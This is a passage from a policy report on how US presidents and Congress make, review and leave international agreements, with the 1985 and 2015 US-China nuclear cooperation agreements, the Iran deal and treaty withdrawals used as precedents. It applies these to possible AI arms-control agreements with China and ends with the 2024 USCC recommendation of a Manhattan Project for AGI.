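A president could also argue that, read literally, the statute restricts only action taken under an "Act", so a promise based only on the president's constitutional powers might fall outside it. The Justice Department's account of what Congress intended in 1961 counts against this reading. Judges might refuse to decide the question, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement.

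### A limit on military AI

The president would need a treaty or a new law to agree with China to a binding ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval, because armed drones are armaments in any ordinary sense and giving up a whole class of them would be militarily significant. In November 2023, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping were about to pledge such a ban. Breaking Defense noted at the time that US law "arguably prevents" a president from doing so without Congress.

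Whether the statute applies could depend on the details of the ban. If the ban covered only weapons the Pentagon had already decided not to build, the president could argue that it had no military significance. A non-binding version would avoid the statute altogether. The United States took that approach with its Political Declaration on military AI, which 45 other countries, but not China, had endorsed by the 2023 summit.

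### A cap on civilian training runs

The United States and China could agree that no company in either country would train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Whether the statute applies to such an agreement depends on whether civilian models, or the chips that train them, are "armaments of the United States".

The ordinary meaning of the words in section 2573(b) suggests that it does not cover AI models. Companies own the models, and most people use them for work unrelated to war. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts AI with missiles and landmines because AI has countless non-military uses. A reporting rule in the same chapter of the U.S. Code lists "armaments" in one clause and "technology with potential military application" in another. Congress could have used the second phrase in section 2573(b) if it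 had wanted to cover dual-use technology.

Opponents of a cap could also point to the act's U.S. Code definition of arms control, which covers "armaments of all kinds" and so leaves room for new ones. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. A senator who agreed would probably call a cap on AI militarily significant, no matter who owned the computers. A limit on companies would also limit the armed forces if they depend on commercial models.

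The ABM Treaty offers a precedent for capping civilian equipment. It restricted radars of a certain type above three million watt-square metres (power multiplied by antenna area), because a large enough radar could help guide missile defences even if a government had built it for air traffic control. It made exceptions for uses such as tracking objects in space. A cap on training runs would work similarly, with a measurable threshold that applied whatever the owner's purpose. But the radar limit was part of a treaty about weapons, so nobody had to decide whether an air traffic radar was itself an armament.

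A cap that applied only to civilian developers would probably fall outside the statute, but China would have little reason to accept one that exempted the Pentagon's own training runs. Covering those runs would make the cap much harder to keep outside the statute. Either way, the president would need Congress to make private companies comply. One law could do that and authorise the agreement, which would satisfy section 2573(b).

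### A ban on AI control of nuclear launch

A binding promise to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons would restrict how the United States uses its arsenal but would not remove any warheads. It would also match existing policy, since Breaking Defense reported that the United States, Britain and France had already committed to "maintain human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. A limit that the armed forces already observe is hard to call militarily significant, so a president could probably make this promise as a sole executive agreement.

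The case would be weaker if the ban went beyond the launch decision. The commitment with Britain and France covered actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out. A binding version of that wording might restrict software that analyses warnings of an attack, and senators could reasonably argue that this limits the armed forces. They could also object that a binding promise would tie future presidents to what is now only a policy. Biden and Xi avoided these questions in 2024 by making their statement on the subject non-binding.

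### The Senate's objections to ordinary law

Many senators have never accepted that the 1972 freeze set a general precedent. Even at the time, one senator who supported it called it "an obligation to be solidified and expanded in treaty form", according to the Congressional Record. Jackson's amendment asked for the next agreement to be a treaty, and the Senate has repeated this in its declarations on later arms control treaties.

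Opponents of approving such agreements by ordinary law argue mainly that it undermines the Constitution's treaty process. The framers required a two-thirds Senate vote so that the country would make lasting commitments only with broad agreement, while ordinary law needs only majorities in both chambers. If presidents can choose the procedure after counting votes, they can use ordinary law whenever they lack two-thirds of the Senate, and the rule no longer protects the minority. Senators also have an interest in keeping a power that the House does not share.

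The dispute came up again in 1996, when a Senate defence bill would have stopped President Bill Clinton from making substantive changes to the ABM Treaty, including adding new countries, except by treaty. The Justice Department expressed "serious doubts" about whether this was constitutional in *Constitutionality of Legislative Provision Regarding ABM Treaty* (1996), an opinion reproduced by the Medical and Public Health Law Site. The department thought the bill interfered with the president's powers to interpret treaties and recognise foreign states.

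That November, the department went further in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996). It concluded that Congress could pass an ordinary law authorising a president to make substantial changes to an arms control treaty, if the other parties agreed. The department's lawyers reasoned that Congress can already override a treaty inside the United States, and that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved the action. Their view is not neutral, because they worked for the executive branch. But the 1961 statute, which the Senate itself passed, supports it, and a declaration attached to a later treaty does not repeal the statute.

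Forty-one senators can block an AI agreement by holding up the joint resolution, even if they lose the legal argument. A president who chose ordinary law over a treaty would need seven fewer senators but also a majority in the House.

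## The 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with China

Congress has twice let a binding agreement with China on a dangerous dual-use technology take effect. In July 1985 the Reagan administration signed an agreement that allowed American companies to sell China nuclear reactors, parts and fuel for peaceful purposes. President Reagan told Congress it was the first such agreement with a Communist country (Reagan Library, 1985). Congress approved it that December, but attached conditions that no president met for 12 years. A replacement took effect in 2015 without a vote in either chamber.

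### How section 123 works

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the United States to make a framework agreement with a country before exporting reactors or their fuel to it. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) classes these as congressional-executive agreements. They set the terms for trade but do not guarantee it, and each export still needs its own licence.

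The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, lists nine guarantees for such agreements. Among other things, the other country must promise not to use what it receives for any military purpose, and not to pass it on or reprocess spent fuel without American consent. Reprocessing separates out plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The requirements are looser for recognised nuclear-weapon states such as China, which do not have to open all their civilian facilities to international inspectors.

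Congress then reviews the agreement in a fixed order:

1. The president sends the text to the two foreign affairs committees with an assessment of the proliferation risks, and consults them for at least 30 days.
2. The president formally submits the agreement to Congress, with a written finding that it poses no unreasonable risk to national security. This starts a 60-day review.
3. Each chamber automatically receives a resolution on the agreement. If a committee has not acted after 45 days, the resolution leaves the committee without its consent.
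4. After 60 days the agreement can take effect, unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution of disapproval.

Long recesses do not count towards the 90 days, and the count starts again if Congress adjourns for good.

A president may waive any of the nine guarantees on national security grounds, but Congress must then pass a law approving the agreement. So if Congress does nothing, an agreement with all nine guarantees takes effect, but one that lacks any of them does not. Congress adopted this rule on 12 July 1985, 11 days before the China agreement was signed. It replaced a legislative veto, which the Supreme Court's ruling in *Chadha* had left open to legal challenge.

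### The objections in 1985

American and Chinese officials initialled the agreement in April 1984, during Reagan's visit to Beijing. Reagan waited 15 months to submit it to Congress, while his officials sought assurances about China's nuclear exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Senator Alan Cranston had reported that Chinese technicians were at a suspected weapons facility in Pakistan. Cranston later raised questions about Chinese nuclear help to Iran.

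Representative Edward Markey, a Democrat, led the opposition in the House. He complained that China's new assurances amounted to a memorandum that the American negotiator had written himself and to which Chinese officials "reportedly nodded their assent". A State Department official later confirmed that China had promised only orally to require safeguards on its own exports. Safeguards are the inspections and record-keeping that check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

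Markey also argued that the agreement's terms fell short of the statute. China had refused to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on what it bought. The agreement said that safeguards "are not required" between two nuclear-weapon states and left the two governments to arrange visits and exchanges of information later. It also obliged each side to consider "favorably" requests to reprocess fuel. Markey argued that Reagan should resubmit the agreement as an exempted one, which Congress would have had to pass a law to approve.

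Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the agreement for Senator John Glenn. Its report, *Nuclear Agreement* (1985), called the language vague but found nothing that should prevent approval. China could already make its own bombs, so it had little reason to divert American material. Building a reactor, using its fuel and cooling the fuel for reprocessing would also take about ten years, which would give Washington time to watch how China behaved. These were good reasons not to fear diversion, but they did not settle whether China was helping Pakistan. The CIA refused the GAO's request for intelligence on China's nuclear activities, so the auditors reached no conclusion on China's proliferation record.

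The administration replied that the negotiations were already improving China's conduct. China had joined the IAEA in January 1984, and by 1985 it required safeguards on its nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons.

### Approval with conditions

Congress passed a resolution approving the agreement with conditions instead of letting the review period run out in December. It preferred the resolution to a stricter bill from Senator John Glenn.

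| Issue | Glenn's bill | The resolution Congress passed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Verification essentially equivalent to IAEA safeguards | The president certifies that the visits and exchanges of information "have been designed to be effective" |
| Reprocessing | China recognises that the United States is not predisposed to agree | The president certifies that the promise to consider requests favourably does not prejudice the American decision |
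| Proliferation | China publishes a detailed written policy | The president certifies that China has given more information and is not violating the relevant US restrictions, and sends Congress a report |

Glenn's bill required action from China, and the GAO thought it would substantially change the conditions under which China had entered the agreement. The resolution put most of the burden on the president, which made it easier for China to accept. Reagan opposed the bill and accepted the resolution, which the Senate passed by voice vote and the House by 307 to 112. He signed the resolution on 16 December as *Public Law 99-183* (1985), and the agreement took effect two weeks later. But no company could get an export licence under the agreement until the president had made the certifications and Congress had been in session for another 30 days.

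A certification is a formal statement by the president to Congress that some fact is true. A law can make an action depend on a certification, which lets legislators vote for an agreement they do not fully trust without changing its text and reopening negotiations. The weakness is that the president decides whether the fact is true. Reagan noted in his signing statement that the law left this decision "exclusively to the President".

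### Twelve years without a licence

Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certifications. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the House voted 418 to 0 for a package of sanctions, and the Senate passed its own by 81 to 10. The resulting law, enacted in February 1990, suspended nuclear cooperation. To lift the suspension, a president had to make the 1985 certifications and certify that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons. The president also had to report either that China had made progress on political reform or that resuming cooperation was in the national interest.

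The long freeze probably did not breach the agreement, because the agreement did not commit the United States to any particular sale.

In 1997 the Clinton administration planned to make certification the centrepiece of a state visit by the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin. Westinghouse, Bechtel and other companies lobbied Congress for access to a market worth as much as $50 billion. Shortly before the October summit, China joined a committee of nuclear exporters and promised in a confidential letter not to start new nuclear projects in Iran. But sixty-two members of Congress had urged Clinton not to certify, and in November the House still voted 393 to 29 to extend the review of any certification from 30 days to 120.

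Clinton certified anyway on 12 January 1998, in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. He used the national interest clause, so he did not have to report any political reform in China. The review ended on 18 March without Congress passing a law to block him. Even a large House majority could not stop a certification without the Senate and, in practice, enough votes to override a veto.

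The 1985 conditions were easy to meet on paper. Clinton certified the arrangements for visits on the basis of a memorandum that the two sides had initialled in 1987 but had not yet signed. They signed it that May. American officials then held up 16 applications to export nuclear technology because China would not give a blanket promise not to pass it on, and the two governments did not settle the procedure until 2003. Westinghouse signed its contract for four reactors in 2007, almost 22 years after the agreement.

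The delay may have helped end China's nuclear cooperation with Iran. The Congressional Research Service reviewed public American intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 and found no sign of such cooperation. But China also had other reasons to want better relations with Washington, so the agreement can't fully explain the change. Chinese companies kept supplying missile technology to Iran and North Korea, and China kept building reactors in Pakistan, which the State Department considered a breach of Nuclear Suppliers Group rules.

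### The 2015 renewal

President Obama submitted a 30-year replacement in April 2015. It gave China advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel at facilities open to IAEA safeguards and added new ways to track the material.

Critics again warned of diversion. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group, doubted that inspections would give timely warning if China seized civilian plutonium for weapons. Others worried that the sealed pumps in Westinghouse's reactor would help China build better nuclear submarines. Supporters answered that China already had enough military plutonium, and that Australia had accounted for all the uranium it had sold there. The Congressional Research Service also thought China was unlikely to enlarge its arsenal significantly. China has since done so, but that does not show that it used American fuel.

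Commerce helped again. A law firm representing the nuclear industry estimated that the Westinghouse contracts supported about 8,000 jobs directly, spread over 20 states. Tom Countryman, the State Department official in charge of non-proliferation, told Congress that exports could support "tens of thousands of high-paying American jobs", according to Bradley (2015), in *Would Renewal of 123 Agreement with China Open Bilateral Supply Partnerships?*

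Two Republican senators, Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton, introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 July. It reached the Senate's calendar automatically, but the Senate took no action on it before the review ended on 31 July. The agreement took effect in October and runs until 2045. The statute probably helped most by letting the agreement take effect without requiring anyone in Congress to vote for nuclear trade with China. No such statute covered the Iran nuclear deal of the same year, and Congress passed a separate law to review it.

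### Restrictions since 2018

The agreement has survived, but much of the trade under it has ended. In 2016 the Justice Department indicted China General Nuclear, a state-owned company, for obtaining American nuclear expertise without authorisation. In October 2018 the Department of Energy announced new limits to stop China from diverting civilian technology to military use. Officials would presumptively refuse exports to China General Nuclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China*. They would still normally approve equipment for existing projects, including Westinghouse's reactors, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* (2018).

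In June 2025, during a trade war, the Commerce Department suspended licences to sell parts to Chinese nuclear plants, according to Reuters' *US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China, sources say* (2025). The suspension may have come too late to have much effect. A Chinese analyst quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) said China had replaced many imported parts, so nuclear restrictions had less force than those on chips.

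None of this required the United States to leave the agreement or ask Congress, because a president can stop issuing licences for trade that an agreement permits.

### What a similar AI statute would need

Congress could pass a law that sets minimum terms for any future AI agreement with China and lets an agreement that meets them take effect after a fixed review. Such a law would need several parts:

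- **Minimum terms.** The law would have to define which models, chips or data centres an agreement may cover and what verification it must include.
- **A risk assessment.** Intelligence agencies would report, partly in secret, on whether the United States could detect cheating.
- **A deadline and a default.** An agreement that met the minimum terms would take effect unless Congress disapproved it, while one that departed from them would need a law to approve it.
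- **A way to revise technical limits.** The Atomic Energy Act allows "subsequent arrangements" under an existing agreement. In 2010 one of these set the procedures for reprocessing at two new Indian plants, and it took effect after Congress let 30 days pass without disapproving it. A similar rule for AI would avoid a full new review each time a computing threshold changed.
- **Power over American companies.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence to export a reactor. An AI law would have to give some agency similar authority over training runs.
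- **Authority to limit the armed forces.** If an agreement covered military AI, the law would have to authorise such limits expressly to satisfy the 1961 arms control statute. Opponents could argue that silence from Congress at the end of a review is not enough.

The closest parallel in Congress is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let legislators review advanced chip sales to adversaries (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025).

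An AI limit would also lack most of the advantages the nuclear agreement had. American companies lobbied for the 1985 agreement because it let them sell reactors to China, which the law otherwise prohibited. Many would probably lobby against an AI limit, since it would restrict what they can now legally do. While presidents withheld certification of the nuclear agreement, no American reactors went to China, which suited the sceptics. If a president withheld certification of an AI limit, both countries could keep training more powerful models.

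Cheating would also harm the United States more under an AI agreement than under the 1985 agreement. China already had nuclear weapons in 1985, and Washington could cut off supplies if China broke its promises. A secret training run could put China ahead while American companies paused training, and the main American response would be to resume training late.

The 1985 agreement is a closer precedent for an AI agreement if the United States offers something in return for Chinese limits and inspections, such as licences for advanced chips. Chipmakers would then have a reason to support the agreement, and a president could stop shipments if China cheated. But legislators who want to block chip sales would object that civilian technology would help China's military, as Markey's allies did about reactors.

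## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, made without Senate consent

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). President Obama made it as a political commitment, so it had no legal force and needed no vote in the Senate. Majorities in both chambers of Congress opposed the deal but could not stop it. Less than three years later President Trump ended American participation, also without a vote.

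### Why Obama chose a political commitment

Obama did not have the votes for a treaty. Republicans held 54 Senate seats in 2015, so he would have needed 21 Republican votes even if every Democrat and allied independent had supported him. That July, Secretary of State John Kerry, who had managed New START on the Senate floor, told a House committee that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

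The State Department gave a different reason in November 2015, after Republican congressman Mike Pompeo asked why the text had no signatures. In a letter quoted by Lawfare, it replied that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document". The department argued that, whatever the deal's legal status, its success would depend on verification and on America's ability to restore sanctions.

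A political commitment was enough because Congress had already given the president the power the deal required. Congress had written many of the sanctions into law, but those laws let the president waive them. A 2011 law, for example, penalised foreign banks that did business with certain Iranian banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), the president can waive the law's oil-related sanctions for 120 days at a time after sending Congress a report and a certification. Obama used such waivers and cancelled several of his own executive orders. Only Congress could repeal the sanctions laws, and the deal gave the United States up to eight years before it had to seek repeal.

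The deal required Iran to act first. Iran shipped out 98% of its enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium for weapons, according to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026). The United States and the European Union suspended their sanctions in January 2016, after international inspectors had verified these steps. Iran could not easily reverse its steps, but a president could restore American sanctions by not renewing the waivers that suspended them.

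### The letter from 47 senators

On 9 March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton of Arkansas published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that any deal Congress had not approved would be a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". Seven Republicans did not sign, including Bob Corker, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who was seeking Democratic votes for a bill to let Congress review the deal.

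Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, answered that revoking the deal would violate international law. American law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove later argued that the next president could not simply drop the deal, because Congress had in effect authorised it by passing the review law. The State Department's letter to Pompeo weakened both arguments, and Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) treated the letter as settling the matter in Cotton's favour.

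The 47 senators who signed the letter could help make their own prediction come true. They had enough votes to block either a treaty or an ordinary bill, so they could deny Obama congressional approval and then point out that the deal lacked it. The letter did not deter Iran, which expected large benefits soon. But senators could just as easily write to Beijing during AI negotiations, and China might be easier to deter because it might have less to gain quickly.

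### How the review act changed the arithmetic

Corker wrote the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act with Democratic help. The White House threatened to veto it until the Foreign Relations Committee approved a softer version by 19 to 0. The full Senate rejected an amendment that would have treated any deal as a treaty, by 57 to 39. It passed the act by 98 to 1 on 7 May, with Cotton opposed, and the House passed it by 400 to 25 a week later.

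The act requires the president to submit any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme to Congress within five days of reaching it, "regardless of the form it takes", so Obama could not avoid the review by choosing a non-binding form. During the review, the president cannot relax sanctions that Congress imposed by law. The review normally takes 30 days, but it took 60 for agreements submitted between 10 July and 7 September 2015 because of the summer recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*. The Iran deal was submitted in that period.

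If Congress did nothing, the president could then waive the sanctions. To prevent that, opponents had to enact a joint resolution of disapproval, which Obama had promised to veto. The figures below assume that every member votes.

| | Treaty | Review act |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The treaty does not take effect | Sanctions relief goes ahead |
| Senators who can save the agreement | 67 | 41, by blocking a vote on disapproval, or 34, by upholding a veto |
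| Senators opponents need | 34 | 60 to force a vote, then 67 to override a veto |
| Role of the House | None | 218 members can pass a disapproval, but 146 can uphold a veto |

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but under the review act, opponents of the deal needed two-thirds of both chambers to override Obama's veto. By 2 September, 34 senators had publicly backed the deal, enough to sustain a veto.

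Obama did not have to use his veto. On 10 September the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on the resolution disapproving the deal, two votes short of the 60 needed. All 54 Republicans and four Democrats voted to end debate. Two more attempts failed the following week. If the deal had been a treaty, the support of 42 senators would have left it 25 votes short of the two-thirds needed for consent. In the House, 269 members voted against a bill to approve the deal, which was a majority but 21 votes short of what a full House would need to override a veto.

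Republicans also argued that the review period had never begun because Obama had not given Congress the texts of Iran's separate arrangements with the IAEA. The House endorsed this argument by 245 to 186. A Senate resolution, summarised in LegiList's *SRES 251*, added that the deal could override the sanctions laws only as a treaty or through new legislation. Neither resolution affected the waivers.

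The act has critics on both sides. *A Sheep in Wolf's Clothing* (Jonas and Davidson 2025) credits it with giving Congress information and a say but describes its defects as dangerous and growing. Just Security argues that Congress should repeal it because it weakened American negotiators and did little for serious oversight. The act also gave a president's opponents less power than the review process for nuclear cooperation agreements, which brings a resolution out of committee automatically. Disapproval under the act followed Congress's ordinary procedures, so a Senate minority could block a disapproval resolution.

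Congress could pass a similar act for AI that, like the Iran act, covers non-binding agreements. But the Iran act had force only because the president needed to waive sanctions. An AI version would need a similar presidential action to block, such as granting export licences for advanced chips. If each country only promised to restrain itself and the president gave China nothing, the law might have little to block.

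### The withdrawal of May 2018

Trump had campaigned against the deal but did not leave it immediately. In April 2017 his administration told Congress that Iran was complying and extended the sanctions relief (Phillips, *State Department Confirms Iran Compliant With Nuclear Deal*). In October 2017 Trump refused to give Congress one of the regular certifications that the review act required. That opened a 60-day period in which Congress could have restored sanctions quickly, without 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans controlled both chambers but did not do so.

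The waivers were harder to sustain because Trump had to renew them every few months, for a deal he had called the worst ever negotiated. He signed the last renewals in January 2018, announced the withdrawal on 8 May, and had restored all the suspended American sanctions by November. He did not need to show that Iran had broken the deal, and inspectors had verified that it was complying. His main complaints were that some of the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles.

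The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* found that past practice supported the president's authority to withdraw from a non-binding deal without congressional approval. Trump could also restore the sanctions on his own, because Congress had let the president decide whether to waive them.

An AI agreement would be safer if it continued by default. Congress twice had a chance to stop the Iran deal and failed to act, so the deal continued. The sanctions waivers, by contrast, ended if the president did nothing. Chip licences that a president had to renew every few months would carry the same risk.

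Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. When President Biden tried to revive it, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again. Biden's administration said it could not give one, and the talks failed.

### The 2026 memorandum

The review act is still law, and in June 2026 it applied to a Republican president's agreement. After a war that began in February, Trump and Iran's president signed a three-page memorandum of understanding that included an immediate American promise to allow Iranian oil exports. Senators from both parties demanded a review. Republican Mike Rounds told reporters that Congress would have to vote on the final deal if the negotiators wanted "something other than a political agreement", according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Congress Receives Iran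 Deal and Some Senate Republicans Immediately Criticize It* (2026) reported that Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, objected to lifting any sanctions in return for more talks.

Trump sent the memorandum to Congress the next day, but the Treasury issued the oil licence without waiting 30 days. Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, argues in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) that this appears to have violated the review act. The administration apparently relied on a Justice Department opinion that it had not shared with Congress or the public. Kittrie adds that the administration did not submit the verification report or the certification the act requires, or the side arrangements that Vice President JD Vance called "gentlemen's agreements".

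The relief lasted about two weeks. The Treasury revoked the licence on 7 July, more than six weeks before it would have expired, according to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Reverses US Sanctions Relaxation Related to US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Jewish Insider's *U.S. revokes Iran oil sanctions relief after Tehran continues attacks* (2026) reported that the Treasury did this because Iran had kept attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, so Washington had not simply changed its mind. In November Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

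The episode showed that Congress can lack a quick way to enforce a review law if a president does not wait for the review to end. The 2015 votes did not test this because Obama waited. Opponents of an AI agreement could face the same problem even if they passed a strong review law.

### Presidents can leave treaties too

Senate consent would not have stopped Trump from leaving the Iran deal. Presidents have ended major treaties on their own, and the courts have not prevented them.

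The leading case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, arose from American relations with China. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would recognise the government in Beijing and end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, which allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed Congress's approval. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court did not, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed.

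Four justices called the dispute a political question that courts should not decide, while Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter. Under Powell's reasoning, a court could still rule if Congress voted to keep a treaty and a president left it anyway.

President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, because he wanted to build missile defences that it banned. He did not accuse Russia of breaking it. Thirty-two members of the House sued, but a judge dismissed their case. Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019, also after six months' notice. That treaty had eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and the Senate had approved it by 93 to 5 in 1988. His administration alleged that a new Russian missile violated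 the treaty, and he also complained that it did not bind China.

Congress has tried to limit presidents' power to leave treaties. A 2019 law required the president to give Congress 120 days' notice before starting to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. Trump ignored the requirement in 2020, and the Justice Department later called it unconstitutional. A stricter 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no president has tested it.

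In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, the law professor Harold Koh argues that Congress should have as large a role in leaving an agreement as it had in making it. Koh would apply this even to the Iran deal, because Congress had been heavily involved. The principle would make congressional approval more valuable to a foreign government, but presidents have not followed it.

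The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) lists three things that determine how the United States can leave an agreement: its form, whether the question is one of international or domestic law, and whether Congress has passed implementing legislation. A president's withdrawal from an agreement does not repeal the law that implements it. If Congress had written limits on AI developers into a statute, American companies would still have to obey them after a withdrawal, unless the statute provided otherwise.

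### How much longer treaties last

| Agreement | Form | In effect for the United States | Later presidents who kept it throughout their time in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan defence treaty | Treaty | 1955–1980, about 25 years | 4 |
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | 1972–2002, almost 30 years | 5 |
| INF Treaty | Treaty | 1988–2019, 31 years | 4 |
| Paris climate agreement | Executive agreement | 2016–2020 and 2021–2026, about 9 years in all | 0 |
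| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | 2016–2018, a little over 2 years | 0 |

The ABM and INF treaties lasted ten times as long as the Iran deal, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of Senate consent. Both parties had already accepted the two treaties, which won almost every senator's vote. The Iran deal had no Republican support in the Senate and would probably have been just as vulnerable under any other legal form. Nyarko's finding that treaties outlast executive agreements has the same problem.

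Some non-binding commitments have also lasted, as the SALT II limits did under Carter and Reagan. Since 1972 the United States and China have based much of their relationship on three joint communiqués, which the Senate never approved. Presidents of both parties have reaffirmed them, though China accuses the United States of breaking the 1982 communiqué by selling arms to Taiwan.

A treaty mainly adds proof that both Democrats and Republicans support the agreement before the other country makes any concessions. It also usually requires notice before withdrawal. The Iran deal had no withdrawal clause for the United States, and Trump gave no formal notice.

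### What this means for China

China has direct experience of the problem because it was a party to the Iran deal. After Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, Chinese companies that bought Iranian oil faced American sanctions again, and in 2019 the United States penalised one of them, the state-owned trader Zhuhai Zhenrong.

Chinese leaders could still have good reasons to sign an AI agreement that might last only one presidential term. If the United States left, China could stop observing its limits. It would lose only what it had already given up and could not recover, so the order in which the two sides act matters a great deal. Iran gave up its uranium first and received waivers that could lapse. China would probably insist on simultaneous steps.

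Even simultaneous steps would not remove the risk. A laboratory that paused training could not recover the lost months by starting again, and China could not take back what American inspectors had learned in its data centres. To offset this, China might ask for a benefit that a later president could not revoke, such as chips delivered at the start. That would be among the hardest terms to get through Congress, where opponents would object to giving China anything before it had shown that it would comply.

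A treaty would reassure China more than a political commitment would, but only if the president could win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. If a president tried and failed, China would learn that at least a third of the Senate opposed the agreement, and it might trust a political commitment less than if the president had never sought a treaty.

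## The 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. It modelled the proposal on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. Congress never created the AGI programme. But the leaders of both parties had chosen the commission's members, and many opponents of an AI agreement with China would start from the commission's view of the competition between the two countries.

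### What the Commission is

Congress set up the USCC in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Commissioner Michael Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that legislators approved normal trade with China but wanted to keep watching China and the executive branch.

The Commission has 12 members, who serve two-year terms. According to the USCC's *Fact Sheet*, the Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three, so each party picks half. The members usually hold six hearings a year, each led jointly by a Republican and a Democrat, and send Congress an annual report.

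Congress does not have to vote on the Commission's recommendations or reply to them. The Commission's legal mandate covers only the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China, so commissioners have little reason to weigh competition with China against other dangers from AI.

### The proposal

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. The first of these was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the commission voted for the report.

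Under the proposal, the executive branch could sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and Congress would supply the money. Federal agencies mostly depend on yearly appropriations, so they struggle to commit to paying for a data centre that will take three years to build.

The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A supplier, such as a chipmaker, that cannot fill all its orders on time must fill DX orders before lower-rated government orders and ordinary commercial ones.

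The Commission set no budget, chose no agency to run the programme and included no safety requirements. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the Commission had left the details of the contracts to the executive branch. He pointed out that the government had also relied on contracts with industry to build the atomic bomb and put a man on the Moon.

The Commission's definition of AGI was confused. The Commission described systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is closer to superintelligence, and a system could meet the first without coming close to it. The difference would matter in a law or an agreement because it would determine when a developer had reached a goal or a limit.

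### The evidence that China was racing

When the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report contained little to support this. Its technology chapter, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), showed that China wanted a powerful AI industry. It described a 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, and about 50 companies developing AI models. It also reported that the Chinese military was buying AI for drones and surveillance.

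The same chapter concluded that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, computing power and models. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Engineers and industry insiders interviewed by the New York Times thought Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the gap at two years or more.

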